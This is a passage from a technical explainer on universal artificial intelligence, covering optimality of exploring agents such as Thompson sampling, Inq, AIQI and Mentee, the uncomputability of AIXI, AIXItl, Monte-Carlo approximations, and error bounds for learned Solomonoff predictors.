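Leike explains why this should work when the environments are deterministic. If the drawn environment is too optimistic, the agent gets less reward than that environment predicts, which is evidence against it. If it is too pessimistic, following its policy may produce no evidence against it, but the agent will sometimes draw better environments and get more reward than the pessimistic one allows. The true environment never loses all of its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it. Leike and colleagues needed a different, more statistical argument for environments that involve chance. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012)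 gives related guarantees for agents that act on favourable hypotheses in finite and compact classes of environments.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal because the agent commits to each environment it samples. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a hidden reward may lie two steps away from the agent's usual path. The agent could turn back after the first step, but in any sampled environment where the first step is worthwhile, so is the second, and the agent has to follow the policy for that environment for a whole horizon. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value falls at least 0.045 below the optimum infinitely often. They leave open whether the method is weakly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later describe it as weakly optimal, but the proof they cite establishes optimality in mean.

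Meeting the guarantee can also mean giving up a lot of reward. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays 1. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 plays the first machine forever, and over a thousand cycles it earns 10 less than it would have by always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one. Even if it spends only one cycle on each, it loses about 500 by the same measure, and it needs some 50,000 cycles to make up the difference. An agent that discounts at 0.9 gives almost no weight to rewards that far off, so the Bayes-optimal agent is right, by its own values, not to search.

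If the environment is recoverable, optimality in mean also limits regret over the agent's whole life. An environment is recoverable if an agent that acts as badly as possible until cycle t and then switches to the best policy can expect nearly the same value from then on as one that followed the best policy throughout, with the difference vanishing as t grows. Leike and colleagues prove that the average regret per cycle then goes to zero, given a well-behaved discount rule. The box with heaven and hell is not recoverable. Geometric discounting makes the assumption very demanding, because the horizon stays fixed and the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery as the agent ages.

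### Why random choices escape the dilemma

The value V(h) averages over the agent's future random choices. If a deterministic agent is about to press Right three times, its gap includes the full loss from doing so. An agent that presses Right with probability 1/t in cycle t has almost no gap before it chooses, yet it will press Right infinitely often.

But that schedule explores too little. The probability of three presses in a row is roughly 1/t³, and these probabilities add up to a finite number, so the runs eventually stop. Committing to all three presses in advance would not help either, because the gap would be large again after the first press.

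Until 2019, nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly optimal over all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that one could in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, which introduced an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, where an expedition of m cycles is the plan with the highest expected information gain over those cycles. In each cycle, it takes the next step of a given expedition with a probability proportional to that gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). It makes a new random choice at every step, so the chance of choosing all three steps of a three-cycle expedition in this way is at most 1 in 46,656.

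These probabilities don't approach zero while there is still something to learn, so Inq keeps completing expeditions until it expects no more information from them. Its chance of exploring then goes to zero. By that point, its predictions over any fixed number of cycles are accurate for every course of action, not only the one it is taking.

### An agent without a model of its environment

All the agents above predict percepts and use those predictions to plan. In February 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduced AIQI, which predicts its own return instead of percepts and does not plan. The return is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H cycles. In each cycle, AIQI predicts the return that would follow each available action, given how it normally behaves, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability, it takes a random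 action instead.

AIQI makes its predictions with a Bayesian mixture, as AIXI does, but the candidates in the mixture are rules for predicting returns. The agent only learns the return from a cycle H cycles later, so AIQI rotates among N predictors, where N is at least H. If N is 104, for example, one predictor handles cycles 1, 105, 209 and so on. By the time that predictor is used again, the agent knows the actual return for the predictor's previous cycle.

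Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly optimal up to an error ε, meaning that with probability one its gap eventually stays at most about ε. The designer chooses ε and sets the other quantities to match. For an error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas allow 104 predictors, one random action per 1,000 cycles, and a return calculated over 66 cycles and rounded to one of 1,000 levels.

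The proof first shows that the predictions become accurate along the agent's own path. Because the agent always has some chance of taking each action, the predictions must also become accurate for short departures from that path. AIQI then nearly always takes the action with the highest true return, given how it will act afterwards. If changing any single action over the next few dozen cycles would gain very little, changing the whole policy cannot gain much either, because discounting makes later cycles unimportant.

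Lattimore and Hutter's argument rules out a permanent error below 1/4 only for deterministic policies, so it doesn't cover AIQI, which sometimes acts at random. Suppose AIQI faces the two buttons, where pressing Right three times in a row may release a hidden reward. With the settings above, it presses Right at random about once in 2,000 cycles and loses only 0.00025 reward per cycle by doing so. The probability of three random presses in a row is about one in eight billion, but AIQI will certainly make them eventually and find the reward if there is one.

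AIQI may take a very long time to do well. With two actions and these settings, the proof guarantees a gap of 0.1 only once the predicted and true probabilities differ by at most about 10⁻¹²⁹. AIQI might do well much earlier, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Reducing the rate of random actions over time would remove the permanent loss, but could leave too little exploration. Cohen and colleagues point out that with a rate of 1/t, an agent can miss opportunities that arise only in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because it is expected to take only one random action across all those cycles. Inq avoids this by basing its exploration on how much is left to learn. AIQI keeps its rate fixed and accepts a small permanent loss.

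Kim and Lee's theorem also requires a grain of truth, which here means that the mixtures give positive weight to the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. This condition is circular, because those probabilities depend on how AIQI acts, which depends on the mixtures, but a known construction satisfies it.

AIQI also lacks AIXI's self-optimization property, which concerns learning from histories produced by another policy. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy becomes optimal after such histories in every environment of a given class, then so does the Bayes-optimal policy for that class. AIQI can fail to do so because it learns what returns followed each action under the other policy. For example, if it learns from the records of a driver who always takes a wrong turn after crossing a bridge, it will associate the bridge with long journeys and avoid it, even if crossing the bridge and then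 turning the right way is the fastest route. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases of this kind AIQI does not come close to optimal, although another policy does.

### When thorough exploration is fatal

Asymptotic optimality is a questionable goal wherever mistakes can be permanent. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal even if it actively works its way into a hell it cannot escape. The criterion also sets no deadline, so an agent that wastes its first billion cycles can still satisfy it. This is true even with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives little weight to rewards more than 44 cycles ahead.

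Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent has to seek out danger. They assume that the true environment never offers a way to get near-maximal rewards forever. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, and the agent has tried some plan in it only finitely many times. Then some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen, but trying the plan once more in that environment would lead to near-maximal rewards forever. An agent that never tries again would fall far short of optimal there forever. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan, for any number of cycles, infinitely often.

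Some of those plans may be deadly. If a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000, and over infinitely many attempts it is zero. The only alternative the theorem allows is that the agent at some point loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would have lost many of its normal abilities, but accept that a chess program would not. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this way, even in environments where the assumption about heaven fails.

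AIQI, a later agent, faces the same danger because it sometimes acts at random. With the settings above, if one of two buttons is deadly, AIQI will press it after about 2,000 cycles on average, however certain it is of the consequences.

Cohen and colleagues recount that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question. A strongly optimal agent in his position would have to jump. They therefore think AIXI behaves reasonably when it stops exploring, since it may have decided that the risk is too great.

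Bayes-optimality may not be the right standard either. A reader raised it as an alternative in an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The reply was that how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and nothing ensures that the prior strikes the right balance between learning and staying safe.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that gets information from a mentor who already has it. Mentee maximises expected reward most of the time, but when it explores, it lets the mentor choose the action. It explores more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that, with a bounded horizon, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. In a simple simulated environment with permanent traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically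 optimal agents. The mentor must be someone who can be trusted with the task, such as a pilot for flying, and even a perfect mentor cannot help an agent that makes an irreversible mistake before asking.

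## How far beyond computation is AIXI?

No program can work out AIXI's next action for every history, however long it runs. Genewein and colleagues call this the "big crux", and the Legg–Hutter score has the same problem. Some uncomputable problems are easier than others, because a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer. Whether AIXI is one of these easier problems depends on details of its definition.

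### Why no program can compute the mixture

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If such a checker existed, someone could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Solomonoff's prior gives a string x the probability M(x). A computer can approach M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) to a total for each program that prints x. But at any moment some programs are still running, and there is no general way to tell which of them will print x later.

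An exact value of M(x) would reveal whether any given program ever prints x. For a 20-bit program, one could run all programs until the total weight of those that have printed x is less than 2⁻²⁰ below M(x). If the 20-bit program has not printed x by then, it never will, because its weight of 2⁻²⁰ would push the total above M(x). Any halting question can be put in this form by using a program that prints x once some other program has stopped. A method for computing M would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

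*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives a different proof, which shows that any predictor as general as M must be uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute M's predictions. It could then build a sequence by always adding a bit that M gives a probability of at most 1/2, so M would give the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the sequence would be computable, so it would have some prior weight, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and by dominance M would have to give the first n bits at least that probability for every n, which is impossible once n reaches 101.

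The same idea shows that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment could run a copy of it, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and give reward 1 forever once the agent does something else. This environment would have some prior weight w, and its weight would never fall below w because it fits everything the agent sees. AIXI would therefore always value a departure from the copy's actions at w or more. But its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, which is 0 in this environment. Once that estimate fell below w, AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

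### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how many alternating phrases, "there is" and "for every", it takes to state them in terms of facts that a program can check. "This program stops" takes one phrase, because it means that there is a step at which the program stops. "This program stops on every input" takes two, because it means that for every input there is a step at which the program stops. Logicians write Σₙ for questions whose n alternating phrases start with "there is", Πₙ for those whose phrases start with "for every", and Δₙ for those that can be stated either way.

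An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly gives the right answer to every question of a particular kind. Each level from the third upwards needs a stronger oracle than the level below it does.

| Level | What it takes to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: computable (Δ₁) | A program that stops with the right answer | Is this number prime? |
| Approachable from below (Σ₁) | A program that outputs "yes" eventually if that is right, and may otherwise run forever | Does this program ever stop? |
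| 2: limit computable (Δ₂) | A program that revises its answer finitely often and ends up right | Does exactly one of these two programs stop? |
| 3 (Δ₃) | The same, with an oracle for the halting problem | Does this program stop on every input? |
| 4 (Δ₄) | The same, with an oracle for questions like the one above | Does this program stop on every input from some point on? |

For the limit-computable example, a program can start with the answer "no" and run the two programs side by side. It switches to "yes" if one of them stops and back to "no" if the other also stops, so it revises its answer at most twice.

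The levels also apply to numbers. M(x) is approachable from below, since the running total only rises. A prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, the probability of the longer string divided by that of the shorter one, so its estimates can rise or fall. If the estimates of the two numbers go from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.4, and then to 0.3 and 0.6, the estimated prediction goes from 1/4 to 3/4 to 1/2. Both estimates converge, so the prediction is limit computable.

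No program can approximate M's predictions from below. If one could, a program could search for a run of zeros long enough for the probability of another zero to rise above 1/2, add a 1 instead, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, so M's predictions for it would have to approach certainty, yet each of those 1s would have had a probability below 1/2. Leike and Hutter credit this short proof to Tom Sterkenburg.

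Rescaling M so that its predictions sum to one keeps them limit computable, but on at least some universal machines, removing the programs that print only finitely many symbols makes the predictions no longer limit computable. Removing those programs requires determining which programs print forever. Like determining which programs halt on every input, this is not limit computable.

### Where AIXI falls

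Hutter's 2005 book defines AIXI's value for an unlimited lifetime by extending the expectimax formula to longer and longer horizons. This is the iterative value, which ignores rewards received in futures that end. The recursive value comes from the cycle-by-cycle formula, which counts them. Apart from a common scaling factor, the two values are the limits, as the last cycle m grows, of

iterative: Σ ξ(percepts up to cycle m) · (γₖrₖ + … + γₘrₘ)

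recursive: Σ ξ(percepts up to cycle t) · γₜrₜ, added up for t = k, …, m

They agree if the interaction is certain to continue forever, but AIXI's mixture always leaves some chance that it ends.

Leike and Hutter classified both versions in 2015. In the table, "near-optimal" means that the policy's value is always within a chosen error ε of the best possible value.

| Agent | Optimal: upper bound | Near-optimal: upper bound | Hardness, for both |
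|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Level 2 | Level 1 | None stated |
| AIXI, iterative value, discounted | Level 4 | Level 3 | "Stops on every input" |
| AIXI, iterative value, fixed lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 | Halting problem |
| AIXI, recursive value | Level 3 | Level 2 | Halting problem |

An upper bound means that some policy of this kind is at or below the stated level. A hardness result means that access to the policy's actions would be enough to answer every question of the stated kind. The hardness results for AIXI hold on specially built universal machines, and those for near-optimal policies require ε to be small enough. The fixed-lifetime row treats the lifetime as an input because, for any single lifetime, the optimal policy is a finite table that some program can print.

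To prove the hardness of the recursive version, Leike and Hutter add an environment to the mixture. It behaves like the ordinary mixture until the agent has observed a row of ones followed by a zero, where the number of ones specifies a program. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise ends the interaction. The new environment has a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture's weight of 1/8 is too small to change which action is better. The better action is better by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the optimum must choose it, and its choices solve the halting problem.

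The later journal version fixes problems that readers found in a definition and a proof, and it gives the same levels for AIXI. Its abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, which is a little stronger than what its theorems prove. For the iterative value, the hardness result rules out limit computability on some machines. For the recursive value, which the journal version adopts as its standard definition, the paper proves only that AIXI is at least as hard as the halting problem and no higher than level 3. The halting problem is itself limit computable, so these bounds leave open whether exact recursive AIXI is limit computable.

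### Ties that nobody can detect

Ties between actions raise the level of incomputability of exact optimality, even when the agent knows its environment. Suppose a screen shows a program, and the agent then makes one permanent choice. Left gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. Right gives 1/2 per cycle until the program stops, and then 1 per cycle if the program printed 1 or 0 per cycle if it printed 0. The environment is computable, since it only runs the program one step per cycle.

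If the program never stops, the two actions are equally good. But no computable policy chooses optimally for every program, because a program on the screen could compute the agent's choice and then make it wrong by printing 0 if the agent chooses Right and 1 if it chooses Left.

The difficulty disappears if the agent is allowed a small error. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can run the program for 44 steps before it chooses. If the program has not stopped by then, the remaining rewards carry less than 1 per cent of the weight, so a wrong choice reduces the value by less than 0.005. The same method works in any known computable environment that never ends. The agent calculates everything up to its effective horizon and ignores the rest. This calculation is computable but hardly practical, since even with two actions and two percepts there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible futures of 44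 cycles.

AIXI's values are only limit computable, so its ties are harder to detect. Suppose Left gives a reward of 1 forever. Right leads to one of infinitely many environments, the first with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4 and so on. The nth environment gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program stops on input n, and nothing otherwise. The actions tie only if the program stops on every input. If the agent's rule is to choose Right in a tie, determining its choice requires answering a level 3 question. The difficulty comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule, since always choosing Left would be optimal and trivial to compute. An agent that considers only the first ten inputs misjudges the value of Right by less than 0.001.

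If some error is allowed, a program can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than that error. The estimates converge, so the program changes its choice only finitely often. Errors in successive choices can add up, but with a discount factor of 0.9, losses of at most 0.001 per choice add up to at most 0.01. Leike notes that the allowed error can also shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent ages, without raising the level. The agent's value then converges to the optimum.

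### Rewards that count only if the interaction never ends

Accepting a small error is not enough for the iterative value with discounting. Suppose Left gives a reward of 1/2 per cycle forever. Right gives a reward of 1 per cycle, but before the nth reward the environment runs a certain program on input n and waits for it to stop. If it doesn't stop, no further percept arrives and the interaction ends.

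If the program stops on every input, Right has an iterative value of 1. If it runs forever on even one input, however late, every future after Right has probability zero once the horizon is long enough, so the iterative value of Right is 0 regardless of earlier rewards. Choosing a policy that comes even within 0.4 of the optimum therefore requires determining whether the program stops on every input. Leike and Hutter say that the iterative value conditions on surviving forever.

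The recursive value counts the payments that do arrive. If the program first fails to stop on input 10, the agent gets nine payments, worth 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61, which is more than the 0.5 from Left. To estimate the value to within 0.01, the agent only needs to know which of the first 44 inputs the program stops on. Another program can start by assuming that it stops on none of them and revise this at most 44 times, so the question is limit computable.

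When no reward is negative, extending the horizon never lowers the recursive total, because it adds new terms and leaves the old ones unchanged. A program can therefore approximate the total from below. It can do the same for the probability of the history so far, and dividing the total by that probability gives a limit-computable value. In the iterative formula, extending the horizon adds rewards from futures that continue and removes rewards from futures that end. The total can then rise or fall, so a program has to approximate one limit inside another.

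*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows that negative rewards can also prevent the recursive value from being approximated from below if the missing probability is interpreted as death. Near-optimal AIXI needs only limit-computable values, which is a weaker requirement.

### Does an ideal have to be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter require any ideal for a "perfect agent" to be limit computable, which is the highest level of computability that a computer can approach without an oracle. They argue that an ideal beyond this level would be useless as a guide to practical work.

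The requirement is too strict if it applies to exact policies, because a program that switches forever between two equally good actions never settles on a policy but loses no reward. It makes more sense to ask whether a program can approach the ideal's value, and near-optimal AIXI with the recursive definition passes that test. The requirement also favours the recursive definition over the iterative one. This supports the requirement, because there is an independent reason to prefer the recursive definition, which is that it correctly counts rewards that arrive before an interaction ends.

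There is some historical evidence that an ideal above level 2 can still be useful. Joel Veness and colleagues published their practical approximation of AIXI in 2011, when the iterative definition was standard and nobody had yet classified it. But their agent planned over a fixed horizon, where even the iterative version has near-optimal policies at level 2, so the example does not show that an ideal can guide research when every version of it is above level 2.

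Other ideal agents can also be made limit-computable. BayesExp, which explores when it expects to learn enough, is at level 3 as originally defined because it relies on exactly optimal policies. Leike and Hutter replace these with near-optimal policies whose errors shrink over time, which makes the agent limit-computable and keeps it weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike's thesis also gives a limit-computable construction for agents that have to predict one another.

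### No signal that the answer has settled

Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can give a provisional answer whenever it is interrupted. The comparison is fair, except that a limit computation need not guarantee anything about its current answer, while many anytime algorithms come with an error bound. For example, a program that calculates π can guarantee that its first hundred digits are correct.

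The simplest limit computation for the halting problem outputs "no" until the program stops and then switches to "yes". A very short program can count to 10¹⁰⁰ and then stop, and until it does, the answer is wrong. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that no procedure can name, for every such converging computation, a stage after which the answer will not change, even if the answer changes at most once. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, because one could run the halting computation up to the named stage and read off the answer. For the same reason, there is no computable bound on the waiting time.

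An agent has to act at some point, so its designers must decide how long it may calculate in each cycle. Letting this time grow as the agent ages would not ensure that its choices eventually become correct, because every cycle brings a new history, and it is unknown how long the calculation needs to settle for each one.

Any computable time limit turns the agent into a computable policy. On the universal machines built for the hardness proofs, every computable policy has a value at least 1/9 below AIXI's after some history, measured under AIXI's prior. The limit-computable version of BayesExp also loses its guarantee of weak asymptotic optimality under such a time limit, since no computable deterministic policy has that property.

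## What survives when AIXI is approximated?

No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. In one specific sense, it is at least as good as every program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per cycle.

### Searching all short programs

Hutter first considered planning with a mixture limited to environments of length at most l and running time at most t. The resulting agent is guaranteed to do as well as another agent only if that agent plans by exhaustive search. In chess it would be superior to an exhaustive search that takes t steps, but it would need 2ˡ times as long, and an exhaustive search with a realistic t plays very badly. AIXItl therefore searches through policies instead of environments.

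In each cycle, every candidate program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can expect from then on, as measured by AIXI's mixture. A program that simply output an enormous estimate would always be chosen, so AIXItl admits only programs that come with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true value. A program can meet this requirement by adding up the reward it has found so far and outputting no more than that total, which can approach the true value from below.

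1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl writes out every string of a chosen length P and checks whether it is a proof, in a fixed logical system, that some program never overrates itself.
2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and discards those longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for t steps. A program that has not answered by then gets a claim of 0.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

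Hutter proves that, after every history, the value AIXItl reports is at least as high as the value reported by any program that is within the length and time limits and has a short enough proof that it never overstates its value. The computation time per cycle is of order t · 2ˡ.

If the limit on program length, l, is 100 bits, enough for about twelve letters of text, there are up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run in each cycle. At a microsecond per program, one cycle would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, or three million times the age of the universe. The preparation, which searches through proofs of up to P bits, takes even longer, about P² · 2ᴾ steps. P must be larger than l because a proof about a program must contain the program. If P is 1,000, the preparation takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

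Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need computing resources to grow very rapidly for intelligence to improve linearly. In AIXItl, each extra bit of maximum program length, l, doubles the computation needed for each cycle. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If all this growth went into AIXItl, l could rise by about three bits a year.

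AIXItl therefore shows only what is possible in principle. If some program can act intelligently within given limits and can justify its choices, then one fixed and fully specified algorithm can do as well, apart from a constant factor and a constant delay. Even this guarantee is qualified, because the theorem compares the values that programs claim and can prove, not the rewards they earn. If one program has a true value of 0.9 but can prove only 0.3, and another has a true value of 0.4 and can prove 0.4, AIXItl follows the second. Each claim also assumes that the same program will choose all the later actions, whereas AIXItl may switch programs in every cycle. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually difficult.

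Hutter's example of a coded message shows that AIXI ignores the difficulty of computation. Decrypting a message without the private key is easy for AIXI because the decryption rule has a very short description: factor the public key, then apply the standard formula. AIXI needs almost no data to learn this rule. AIXItl would have to find the factors, and he says no practical amount of preparation time would be enough.

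### Context trees and sampled futures

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) introduced the first practical approximation of AIXI. It gives up universality and replaces both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts, the mixture over all programs and the search through all futures.

One approximation of AIXI uses a mixture of context trees, which predict the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. A tree either ignores the last bit or treats the cases 0 and 1 separately. If it separates them, it can do the same with the bit before that in each case, and so on up to a maximum depth. There are 458,330 such trees with a maximum depth of 5 and about 210 billion with a maximum depth of 6.

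A data-compression method from 1995, context tree weighting, averages over all of them without listing them. At each point, a tree either stops or splits, so the average has two parts:

P(here) = ½ · P(if the tree stops here) + ½ · P(0-branch) · P(1-branch)

When a new bit arrives, the computer updates only the nodes that match the recent history, which means six nodes in a tree of depth 5. Smaller trees get larger prior weights, so some of AIXI's preference for simplicity survives.

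With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees, one that ignores the last bit and one that uses it, and each starts with a weight of 1/2. If the source alternates between 0 and 1, then after an initial 0 and twenty more bits, the tree that uses the last bit outweighs the other by about 185,000 to 1. But a tree cannot use anything further back than its depth, so it would never learn a rule that depends on a bit a thousand places earlier, even though a short program could express that rule.

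Veness and colleagues prove that the mixture's error bound carries over in a weaker form. For any tree in the class with prior weight w, the total squared error is at most ln(1/w) plus the total relative entropy between the true environment and that tree. The second term is zero if the tree matches the environment exactly. Otherwise, it may keep growing for as long as the agent runs.

Even tiny problems have too many possible futures for the full planning calculation, so the agent samples some of them. It imagines an action, draws a percept from the mixture, updates the mixture as if that percept had arrived, and repeats these steps until it reaches the horizon. It stores the average reward that followed each imagined action and uses these averages to decide which futures to sample next. As the number of samples grows, the averages converge to the values the full calculation would give.

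Because the agent updates its mixture within these imagined futures, it can in principle see when an experiment is worthwhile, as AIXI does. In practice, the default settings also made it act at random at least 99 per cent of the time at first, and less often later. AIXI has no such rule, so its approach to exploration survived only in part.

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) tested the agent on toy problems, from simple games with no hidden information to small problems with some, and called the results encouraging. One game was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, this averages 0.25 per round, while ignoring the opponent's habit averages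 0. The agent could reach optimal play in games like this, but it needed a lot of computing for such small problems.

This work is fifteen years old and did not lead to a general method. Genewein and colleagues say that researchers are actively working on better approximations but have yet to find practical algorithms that scale.

### Skipping the search

Sampling futures takes up most of the agent's time. AIQI predicts its own return instead of percepts and needs no search. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee compared a computable version, which uses context trees to predict the return, with the 2011 agent on rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game with three cards, and a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent has to find a goal. They ran each experiment eight times with different random seeds.

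For the same running time, AIQI earned more reward than the older agent in all three games, but it also had far more experience. AIQI played 100,000 cycles and learned throughout, while the older agent played 10,000 and learned only during the first 5,000. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee shortened the older agent's runs and, in the grid, also cut its search to 40 sampled futures per decision. In rock-paper-scissors, its rate of random actions fell by only 0.001 per cent per cycle, so it was still acting at random about 95 per cent of the time when it stopped learning. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older agent can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computing.

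The experiments suggest that, in small problems, predicting returns is an alternative to planning that takes little computation. They don't test AIQI's theorems, because the settings differ from those in the proofs and context trees may not be able to represent the true pattern of returns.

### Training a network to imitate the mixture

A neural network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture without calculating it. Researchers repeatedly draw an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the prior weights, and use it to generate a sequence. They train the network to predict each next symbol, with a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that occurred. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the mixture itself.

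For example, let half the training sequences come from a source that always produces 1 and half from a fair coin. Among the sequences that begin with 111, eight out of nine come from the first source, so the next symbol is 1 in 17 cases out of 18. A network that minimises its loss has to predict 1 with that probability, which is what Bayes' rule gives. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new source only through the symbols in its input.

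Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe a proposal by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues to approach the universal mixture by training a network on sequences generated by random programs. The designers limit the programs' length and running time, and relax these limits as the network grows. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives a different, efficient method for universal prediction that works if one can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit.

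A real network only comes close to the lowest loss. Let η be the amount by which its average loss exceeds the mixture's, in bits per sequence. An η of 0.001 is demanding, since for sequences of a thousand symbols it allows only a millionth of a bit per symbol. Li and Teng ask how much of the mixture's error bound still holds with a gap this small.

### How a small average error can hide a large one

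The exact mixture's total squared error in an environment of complexity K is at most about K, whatever the length of the sequence. Li and Teng prove that for a learned predictor the bound becomes, up to a constant factor,

K + η · 2ᴷ

For an environment with K = 20, an η of 0.001 gives an extra term of 0.001 × 1,048,576, or about 1,049, compared with 20 for the exact mixture.

The extra term arises because η is an average over the training sequences. An environment with a weight of one in a million supplies about one in a million of those sequences, so the network can do very badly there with almost no effect on its average loss.

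Li and Teng show with an explicit construction that this can happen. Suppose an environment produces a particular opening and then zeros forever, and that this opening appears in one training sequence out of 2²⁰. A predictor could agree with the mixture everywhere, except that after this opening it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for 1,048 steps. Each of these steps adds at most one bit of loss, and only in one sequence out of 2²⁰, so η is below 0.001. But in that environment each step adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 524, while the exact mixture's total is at most about 14. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable environments allow an error of order η · 2ᴷ.

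Averaged over environments according to the prior, the excess error of any such predictor is at most ln 2 · η, or 0.0007 in this example. A test drawn from the same distribution as the training data would therefore reveal almost nothing. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can have excellent average scores and still fail on rare tasks. This is plausible, but the theorem shows only that such failures are possible when the loss is low, not that training produces them.

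Approximation also makes the choice of universal machine matter more for prediction. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, building an exact mixture on one and testing it on the other raises its average error by at most about c. For a learned predictor, the bound also includes η multiplied by as much as 4ᶜ, and 4ᶜ is about a million when c = 10.

One remedy is to change the training data so that a family of important but rare environments supplies a share λ of the sequences. The bound on the family's average excess error is then of order log₂(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was originally. For λ = 0.1 and the same η, this is about 3.3 + 0.01. Another remedy is to train on a higher power of the loss, which penalizes rare, very large errors more heavily. If the loss is squared, the extra term grows only with the square root of η/w, but η then measures the excess in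 a different loss, and the bound also grows slowly with the length of the sequence.

### Rarely tried actions

An agent that plans with a learned predictor faces a second problem, because its actions determine which predictions matter. Suwandi extends Li and Teng's result to this case. One policy collects the training data, and the agent later follows another. Let κ be the largest factor by which the new policy reaches some combination of history and action more often than the old one did, when the mixture supplies the percepts. If the old policy took some course of action in one episode out of a hundred and the new policy always takes it, κ is 100. The bound on the total squared error becomes, again up to a constant,

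K + κ · η · 2ᴷ

The table shows how quickly the terms grow when η is 0.001.

| Complexity K | Exact mixture | Extra term, κ = 1 | Extra term, κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 102 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,049 | 104,858 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.1 million | 107 million |

An error this large takes many cycles to build up, since each prediction adds at most 2. Suwandi proves that the product is unavoidable in general. For one fixed universal mixture and one fixed pair of policies, infinitely many computable environments allow an excess error of order κ · η · 2ᴷ. The construction adds an action to Li and Teng's. After the rare opening, the old policy tosses a biased coin once and, with a probability of, say, 1 per cent, takes the rare action for the rest of the episode, while the new policy always takes it. The faulty predictions can then continue for a hundred times as many cycles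 without increasing the error expected under the old policy. Requiring the predictor to be computable does not help, because for each such environment and episode length a computable predictor can be this bad.

The two factors do not always multiply. The limit on a prediction's error depends on how often the training data contained the same history and action. Suppose an environment has a weight of 1/1,000 and the old policy took some action in 1 per cent of episodes. If all environments look alike up to that point, they all supply training data for the prediction, and the penalty factor is 100. If the agent has already seen something that only the rare environment produces, the same history and action occurred in one training episode out of 100,000, and the factor is 100,000.

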